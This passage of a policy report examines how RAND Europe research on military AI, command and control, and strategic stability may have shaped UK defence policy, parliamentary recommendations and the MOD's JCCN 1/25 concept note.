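The study's proposals fall into three groups. The first would boost the UK's own adoption of military AI, with more investment and better protection against accidents and misuse. Black and colleagues argue that acting responsibly includes adopting AI fast enough to deter an aggressor who uses it.

The researchers' second recommendation is to restrict adversaries through a sustained campaign to slow the spread of military AI to terrorists and hostile states, or to make it more expensive for them. This is hard with software. RUSI points out that developers lose control of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once they release them.

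The third group, on governance, is the most detailed:

- raise awareness of military AI risks and share what the UK learns about them;
- agree on ways to build confidence and reduce the risk of escalation, with allies such as the United States and competitors such as China;
- build broad support for norms of responsible behaviour first, and seek binding agreements later;
- work in small groups of countries on the most urgent nuclear and biological risks;
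- explore how AI could help to check compliance with agreements;
- gradually bring the many separate governance initiatives together.

The three groups can work against each other. If Britain adopts AI faster, a rival may feel pressure to do the same. China is also unlikely to share information about its military AI while Britain is trying to hold that AI back. The choice between speed and restraint has become more pressing since the study. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the new British government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. In 2026, Black still favours pursuing both, through responsible adoption and efforts to make international competition less dangerous.

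The proposal for small-group work on nuclear risks has held up best. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, and Perry World House thinks a return to superpower treaties is unlikely to work. It sees modest progress on AI and nuclear risk outside traditional arms control, and thinks agreement may be easier on this subject than on other AI or nuclear questions. Britain can propose such measures, but Chatham House stresses that global safeguards need the United States and China to take part.

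### The September 2026 studies

The three studies in RAND Europe's September 2026 project list address narrower questions about strategic stability. The list describes each study in one line and gives no detailed findings.

In the first study, RAND Europe examined how adversarial AI attacks may affect strategic stability, and recommended ways to make them less likely and less harmful. These attacks aim to make an AI system fail or mislead its users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers machine-learning systems more exposed than traditional software, partly because developers change them quickly and use many open-source components, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. An attack could threaten stability by corrupting a system that warns of missile launches, so that its operators react to a false alarm or ignore a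 real one. They may also be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and so blame the wrong country or none.

The second study concerns non-nuclear C2 and "counter-C2", the means of disrupting an enemy's command. These matter to nuclear stability because the same satellites, radars and communications may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might jam a satellite to stop tank units from coordinating, and the other side might see this as an attempt to blind its nuclear forces. RAND describes a related RAND Europe project that draws on lessons from the Cold War to study this overlap in a war between NATO and Russia.

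The third study is on "novel effectors", but RAND Europe does not specify in its list which weapons it means. Work by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, suggests they could range from hypersonic missiles to lasers and other directed-energy weapons. HCSS finds that emerging technologies can encourage a first strike or disrupt command and warning systems. They can also help states hide or protect their nuclear forces, which may improve stability by reducing the pressure to fire early.

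The studies are still linked to the FCDO's Strategic Stability Programme only by their inclusion in the project list. RAND Europe describes only the C2 study as commissioned, and does not name the client.

The subjects fit the programme closely, which strengthens the case that the FCDO sponsored all three. The FCDO's *Strategic Stability Programme* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction, deterrence and the responsible development of emerging technologies among its themes. For 2026–27, the *Strategic Stability Programme Guidance* calls for a better global understanding of how military AI affects stability, concrete international measures against the most pressing risks, and practical options for handling other new technologies.

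The studies may not come from that year's funding, though. The FCDO planned to announce the results from 22 May 2026, which would have left about four months for the work. It also ruled out projects whose only output is research or workshops. The studies may be part of a larger project or come from an earlier round of funding.

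## How far the research shaped UK defence AI policy

A RAND Europe study could be linked to UK policy if officials cite it, say they used it, or write something that resembles it. A citation is the strongest evidence, although people also cite research to support views they already held. Resemblance is much weaker evidence because MOD staff and RAND researchers probably read much of the same literature. DCDC also gave the C2 researchers some of their definitions, so an idea that appears in both places may have started in the ministry.

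### The 2022 strategy

The MOD published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, before RAND Europe wrote the C2 papers or the 2024 study of military AI, so none of them can have shaped it. Any influence would have to come from earlier RAND work, but the known contributors suggest other sources. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal and former director general of joint force development, told MPs that he recognised whole paragraphs in the strategy his own team had written in 2018, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). The ministry also credits a panel from defence, universities, industry and civil society with advising on the strategy, in its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025).

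### JCCN 1/25 and its sources

The C2 papers had a better chance of influencing policy because DCDC commissioned them to help it write a new concept. In March 2024 the MOD described the project's independent research papers as "designed to introduce the thinking and themes" of a concept note due late that year. The MOD wrote that description long before it finished the note, so it doesn't show which of the papers' findings the note included.

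The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published the note, JCCN 1/25, as *Developing Command and Control* in September 2025. The MOD wrote it for the period to about 2030 and called anything later "highly speculative", whereas RAND Europe had looked ahead to about 2040. The chiefs of staff directed its publication, which gives it some weight inside the armed forces, but it is still only a concept. It sets out aims for the people who design forces and buy equipment, and the MOD had yet to write a plan for achieving them.

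The MOD wants C2 to be integrated, networked, adaptable, AI-enabled and resilient. It drew the ideas behind these aims from several places.

| Idea in JCCN 1/25 | Source the MOD gives |
|---|---|
| The range of organisations in the C2 enterprise | RAND Europe's second C2 paper |
| Trends that make military operations more complex | RAND Europe's second C2 paper |
| Uncertainty about future operations | RAND Europe's first C2 paper |
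| Six ways of working with partners, from coexistence to coalition | NATO doctrine |
| "Probe–sense–respond" as the method for complex situations | Cynefin, a framework for decision-making |
| Three AI tools for headquarters | Dstl's Machine Speed Command and Control Project |
| C2 as a socio-technical system | None |

Three of the 40 numbered footnotes in the main text cite RAND Europe. Six others refer to the Strategic Defence Review 2025, the government's general review of defence.

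The most important citation is for the C2 enterprise, an idea that the MOD defines using RAND Europe's second paper and relies on throughout the note. The ministry argues that because the enterprise includes civilians and foreign partners, officers will often have to win cooperation instead of giving orders. It also wants shared data to reach those partners and training to cover how they work. RAND Europe's researchers had made similar arguments. But the MOD took its scale for working with partners from NATO, so RAND Europe's contribution is clearer on who takes part than on how they should cooperate.

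The MOD's citation of the research for the claim that the future is uncertain is very weak evidence of influence, because the MOD could have made that claim without research. Its wording ("clouded by significant uncertainty") is also close to the title of an article by the American general Mark Milley, which it cites in nearby footnotes.

The third citation supports a list of trends, including global competition, climate change and new technology. The MOD concludes from these trends that the operating environment is becoming more complex. Black and colleagues had declined to confirm that claim in RAND Europe's first paper, so the MOD used the research without one of its main caveats.

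### Dstl's Machine Speed project

Dstl ran the Machine Speed project to demonstrate what AI could do for command and control at the operational level, where commanders plan whole campaigns. The MOD developed its three examples of AI tools from this research.

The first tool would help staff understand the people and organisations involved in a crisis. It would analyse their culture, past behaviour and relationships, then show who matters and how each might react. The MOD considers current assessments of this kind very subjective.

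The second would help with operational design. Planners would enter their aims, assumptions and intelligence, and the software would suggest "decisive conditions", the situations a force must create to reach its goal.

The third, which the MOD calls "argumentation", would record decisions and the reasons for them, look for inconsistencies, and point staff to relevant laws and policies. It would need good speech recognition because officers do much of their planning in conversation.

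In the invented evacuation described earlier, the first tool might have warned that the neighbouring country could close its border. The third might have shown that the plan treated the road's capacity as fixed. Either warning would have helped, but the MOD claims only that such tools "could be plausibly created". Its note includes no trial results showing that they improve decisions.

The operational design tool resembles the interactive optimisation in RAND Europe's fourth C2 paper, where staff describe a problem and software proposes plans. Two Dstl employees advised on that paper, so Dstl could have got the idea from RAND Europe or the reverse, or both could have taken it from earlier work. The MOD credits only Dstl and doesn't cite the fourth paper in the note, although that paper discusses AI the most.

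### Resemblances without citations

The MOD describes C2 capability as a "dynamic, adaptive socio-technical system" that emerges from people, processes, structures, technology and data. RAND Europe's third paper similarly treats C2 as a capability that the ministry must keep developing as a whole. The MOD gives no source for its description, and a short note from the same DCDC project, *The concept of C2 as a capability*, is at least as likely a source as RAND Europe's paper. The MOD lists all five of the project's short notes as background documents, but none of RAND Europe's papers.

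Like RAND Europe, the MOD also wants people to remain central to C2, partly for their ethical judgement and partly because technology can fail. Both want career options for C2 specialists and regular exercises that simulate poor communications. The MOD also wants to control access to each piece of data, as Lucas and colleagues suggested, but it links this proposal to international programmes already under way. These ideas are common in the field, so the overlap doesn't show where the MOD got them.

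The note omits some of RAND Europe's more specific proposals, including a single senior official in charge of C2 and agreed measures of what good C2 looks like. The MOD has promised a supplementary paper on the academic research behind the note, which may explain some of the uncited parallels.

On this evidence, RAND Europe gave the MOD one of the note's central concepts and some of its background analysis. There is no comparable evidence that it shaped the proposals on AI.

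### Evidence to Parliament

RAND Europe also tried to influence policy through Parliament, separately from the research that the MOD commissioned. A House of Commons defence sub-committee was investigating whether the UK had the skills and industry to develop military AI. RAND Europe sent it written evidence in January 2024, and James Black appeared before the MPs on 20 February.

Besides criticising the 2022 strategy, Jouan and colleagues warned, as the 2024 study later did, that the MOD had limited power over AI companies. BAE Systems depends on the ministry to buy its submarines, but an AI company can sell to civilian customers worldwide. They urged the government to support small firms through the "valley of death", the period when a company must fund a new product itself and may never find a buyer. They also saw risks in AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the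 United States. It could give Britain access to American expertise, but American companies might also buy British firms and attract their staff, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014.

Black told the MPs that the MOD had enough strategy and should concentrate on carrying it out. He thought the ministry was comfortable measuring a programme's inputs and activities, and sometimes its outputs, but was worse at measuring whether the programme had the intended effect. For an AI training course, for example, it might count the cost, the classes and the officers who passed, without checking whether those officers later used AI better. Black also said that officials worried more about backing a project that failed than about doing nothing while Britain gradually lost its military advantage. He argued that the MOD would have to give up some older programmes to make room for AI.

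The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) cites RAND Europe repeatedly. MPs quoted Black on procurement, attitudes to risk, and the three armed services working separately on similar problems. The July 2024 election interrupted the inquiry behind the report, and the full committee completed it in the new Parliament.

The committee's recommendations match RAND's most closely on AUKUS. The committee cited a separate RAND report that recommended multinational research and development centres, then suggested such centres itself. This is good evidence that the research influenced the committee, but not that it influenced the MOD.

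Elsewhere, RAND Europe's influence is harder to separate from that of the other witnesses. The committee asked for an action plan with ways to measure progress rather than a new strategy, which fits Black's advice. But Simona Soare of Lancaster University had also put implementation first and criticised the lack of measures, and the technology company Palantir also saw implementation as the problem. The proposal to make the Chief of the Defence Staff responsible for the transformation, including AI, matches what Stringer told the MPs. The committee also wanted Strategic Command, which works across the three services, to keep the services' AI coherent. Jouan and colleagues had suggested something similar, but the 2022 strategy already gave that command a related role.

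Quotations can also make the committee seem to have followed the research more closely than it did. MPs quoted RAND Europe's view that image processing and autonomy were "highly relevant to defence". They then reported that 33 per cent of UK AI firms worked in image processing and 29 per cent in autonomy, whereas RAND Europe had given 7 and 6 per cent for a narrower group of specialist firms.

The committee did not recommend retiring older equipment, which was probably the most politically difficult part of Black's advice. It also accepted the MOD's definition of AI as appropriate for the inquiry, although its own specialist adviser, Kenneth Payne, had questioned the definition's breadth.

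The government replied in April 2025, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Four days after its publication, the defence minister Lord Coaker (2025), in *Defence*, a written answer to a separate parliamentary question, called rapid adoption of AI a key priority and reported more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes. That figure shows how much the MOD is doing, but not whether the work is having the right effect, which was Black's question.

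### The 2024 study and later policy

The evidence that the 2024 study influenced policy is mostly circumstantial. The aims of the FCDO's later Strategic Stability Programme resemble the study's proposals. However, the FCDO had helped to commission the study and commented on it, so the similarity could reflect what the FCDO already wanted to do.

Neither the Defence Committee's report nor JCCN 1/25 cites the study, although both came out after it. This is weak evidence against the study's influence, because the study is about relations between states, while both documents are mainly about building and using military capability.

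The MOD issued its rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, in November 2024, two months after RAND published the study. As a sponsor, the DAU had probably seen the findings well before publication. But the rules cover how the MOD develops and manages AI safely throughout a system's life, so less of the study was relevant to them. Any influence is more likely to appear in diplomacy.

The research could more plausibly have influenced the Strategic Defence Review 2025. The government started the review in July 2024, with terms of reference that mentioned "Digital Age technologies" but not AI. The UK Ministry of Defence now says the review recognised AI and digital warfare as key to stronger and safer armed forces. The study would support that view, but so would the war in Ukraine, which was the Defence Committee's main reason for reaching a similar conclusion. Agreement that AI is important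 is too general to trace to one study.

The study's influence on the 2026 Defence Investment Plan would be even harder to trace, because officials can't turn its ratings of harm into a budget without a lot of further work. If the study did affect spending, it probably did so by changing what officials worried about.

### Current policy and the argument for guardrails

UK policy is to adopt AI quickly while keeping people responsible for its use. JCCN 1/25 proposes a "digital targeting web" that could quickly pass data from any sensor to any weapon and to the people who decide whether to fire it. AI would help process the data, predict threats and identify targets. In the same note, the UK Ministry of Defence wants a person to keep overall control and accountability when AI supports command and control, and describes as "unwanted" leaving military decisions to autonomous systems alone.

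JSP 936 is the MOD's main policy framework for safe and responsible AI. Each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer in response.

In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson argued that Britain's military AI ambitions need guardrails. The MOD already has some written rules, but it is unclear whether they will work under pressure to move fast. The Defence Committee had earlier found that JSP 936 gave detailed guidance on managing risk but showed little sign of the faster pace that the MOD had promised in its procurement reforms. A responsible officer in each organisation could help with both problems by settling disputes early, but only if that person has the authority to stop an unsafe project and the staff to approve a sound one without long delays.

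If the targeting web finds a target and offers a weapon within seconds, the person in control may have no time to check whether the AI has mistaken an ambulance for a military truck. JCCN 1/25 does not specify how much time or information that person should have. It lists C2 for targeting as a possible subject for further work but does not commit the MOD to any. The MOD could not have taken the answer from RAND Europe's C2 papers, because they also left open how much human input is enough.
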